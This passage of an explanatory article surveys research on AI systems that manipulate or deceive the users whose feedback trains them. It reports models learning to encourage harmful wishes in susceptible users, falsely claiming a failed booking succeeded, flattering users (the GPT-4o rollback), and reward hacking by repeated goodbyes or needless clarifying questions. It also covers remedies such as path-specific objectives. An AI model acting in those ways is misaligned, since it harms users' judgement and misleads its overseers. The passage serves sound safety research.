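| Optimal (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads, but it has the lower loss because it makes the coin more predictable. Repeated retraining approaches the stable value of 0.25 instead. Starting from θ = 0, it gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248. In Krueger and colleagues' first test, predicting 0 is likewise stable, but predicting just above 0.5 is better when σ² exceeds 0.25.

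Retraining does not always settle down in this way, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. A stable model can still influence the outcomes it predicts, since the coin would land heads only 70% of the time if θ were 0. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that a system has left people unchanged.

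### Whose preferences should count?

Methods that infer a person's reward usually assume that it stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets it depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values seeing one at −100, but after the first he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further one at +100.

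Suppose leaving Bob alone is worth 0. If he judges each step as it happens, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should convert him. If he judges everything at the end, even one step scores 100. If his original preferences count throughout, the system should never start. The objection to converting Bob is about how his preferences changed, since the system may be right at every step about what he wants.

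Relying on original preferences also causes problems. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist and later begun to have doubts, the system would try to reconvert him. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to become a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

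They compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Which preferences count | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to change her early and collect the reward later |
| Those she has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Those she had at the start | She may be unable to change her mind, or may come to hate the result |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
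| Those she has at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | The system may be able to do very little |
| Those she has now, ignoring all later steps | Tricks with an immediate payoff still work |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must favour the system over inaction | Doing nothing may be the only option |

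Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time resemble the first row. Standard RLHF resembles the second, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. These comparisons are simplified, and small invented examples can prove only that a fault is possible. Carroll and colleagues still see some grounds for optimism, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

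### Learning which users to exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who gave a thumbs up to especially good conversations and a thumbs down to especially bad ones. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without needing paired answers. The updated model talked to more users in the next round.

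| Setting | What users tended to reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or talk users out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To play down the risks so that more users would try it |
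| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, and they became more extreme with further training. In two settings, it sought better ratings by changing what users did. In the advice setting, which the researchers call unrealistic, it played down risks. In the booking setting, it sometimes tried to talk users out of the trip. When it instead claimed that the booking had succeeded, it exploited users' inability to see that it had failed. In the therapy and political settings, it exploited users' existing preferences.

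Williams and colleagues first ran the therapy experiment with users who all rewarded harmful answers, then repeated it with a mix in which only some users were susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose susceptible users approve only of harmful answers and the others only of good ones. A model that gives everyone good answers gets 98% approval, but a model that tells the two groups apart gets 100%. The extra reward shrinks when there are fewer susceptible users, but it doesn't disappear. In the main experiment, the users' background details implied that susceptible users were gullible, but the model also learned to target them from other cues.

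The researchers tried two main remedies. The first was to mix in examples from safety training, up to 75% of the data. This improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. The harmful models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little, and they matched the original model's scores when only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible.

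Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason in writing before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training had involved no written reasoning. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer, so this doesn't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. But the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the experiments show what a model learns if some people give this kind of feedback, not how many people do.

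### Evidence from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

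In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change may have played a part. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback had likely amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. The account describes no test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because the users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. If users prefer agreeable answers, their approval is a poor way to detect that a model has become too agreeable.

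A live experiment at Meta isolated the effect of one kind of user feedback more clearly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's messages would get a heart from users, as about 0.1% of messages did. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on this reward and randomly assigned users to them. Each version received at least a million prompts.

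| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Much of the change was a more cheerful tone. But users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user hadn't finished. Its score from a separate model of helpfulness also fell by about 16%. This is reward hacking more than influence, since it doesn't require users to change. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* reports a similar problem with its coding assistant, which learned to ask clarifying questions because it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write.

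Other experiments suggest that the answers people like can also change those people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Sycophantic answers reduced people's prosocial intentions, but people rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A model trained on such ratings could therefore learn to give answers that alter people's judgement, even if no one intended it.

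In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for related patterns, in which the conversation could distort a user's beliefs or the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which could distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values were rated well below average, probably because these users often expressed regret. Ratings may therefore reflect only the harms that users notice.

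Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same users would have rated different answers, so the ratings don't show that people preferred the worrying part of a conversation. They also tested a standard reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on 360 invented prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't substantially reduce or increase the worrying behaviour.

Together, these studies suggest that people sometimes approve of answers that harm their judgement, and that training on approval changes what a chatbot says. None shows a deployed model learning to change its users because changed users give better ratings.

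### Removing the incentive to influence people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding an agent only for effects that don't pass through certain parts of the world. They call these parts delicate, meaning that they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. People's political beliefs are an example. If a is the agent's action, ā is a default action and Z is the delicate part, the two objectives are

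ordinary: E[R(a, Z as a would make it)]

path-specific: E[R(a, Z as ā would have made it)]

For the apprentice cook, the path-specific objective would score each soup as the diners would have judged it if someone else had been cooking for them all year. He therefore could not raise his score by getting them used to salt.

In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point, and the short one earns 10 but has a person standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still there, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The objective lets the agent respond to a change in the delicate part without giving it a reason to cause one.

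This does not prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues applied their method to Krueger and colleagues' recommender, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as fair to influence. Interests still drifted, but less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' interests somewhat, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are unlikely to be bad. Developers also have to decide what counts as delicate and estimate what would have happened under the default action. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't provide this estimate, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions.

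A simpler version learns a model of a person's preferences, freezes it and uses it to score the agent. The agent then gains nothing by changing the person, but the model becomes outdated if she changes her mind for good reasons. Updating it now and then doesn't fully solve this because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a person the system has already changed may simply confirm her new preferences. The frozen model can also contain errors, as when Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often.

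Shorter horizons limit how far ahead a system looks for rewards. This rules out slow forms of influence and leaves others too little time to earn a reward, as with Bob, whose conversion becomes worthwhile only at the third step. It also rules out some good influence, such as teaching a difficult idea over several lessons. A short horizon can also hide harm, because readers lose trust in clickbait only after they have clicked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the April update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. On Carroll and colleagues' analysis, that could expose the harm done by flattery but also make slower forms of influence worthwhile. A short horizon isn't sufficient protection either, since Williams and colleagues' models learned to deceive users in conversations of only one or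 two turns.

Training on fixed data removes the loop during training, because the learner can't affect people whose judgements are already recorded. But nobody corrects the mistakes the learner makes now, and that correction is a large part of what interaction offers. The loop can also return between training runs. Once developers release a model, its users may change, and their judgements go into the next dataset. Krueger and colleagues warn that training offline is a fragile way to hide an incentive if developers don't know it is there. Choosing between versions by how much live users like them could reveal the incentive, much as population-based training, which copies the best learners, did in their tests. A few such choices would exert far less pressure, though.
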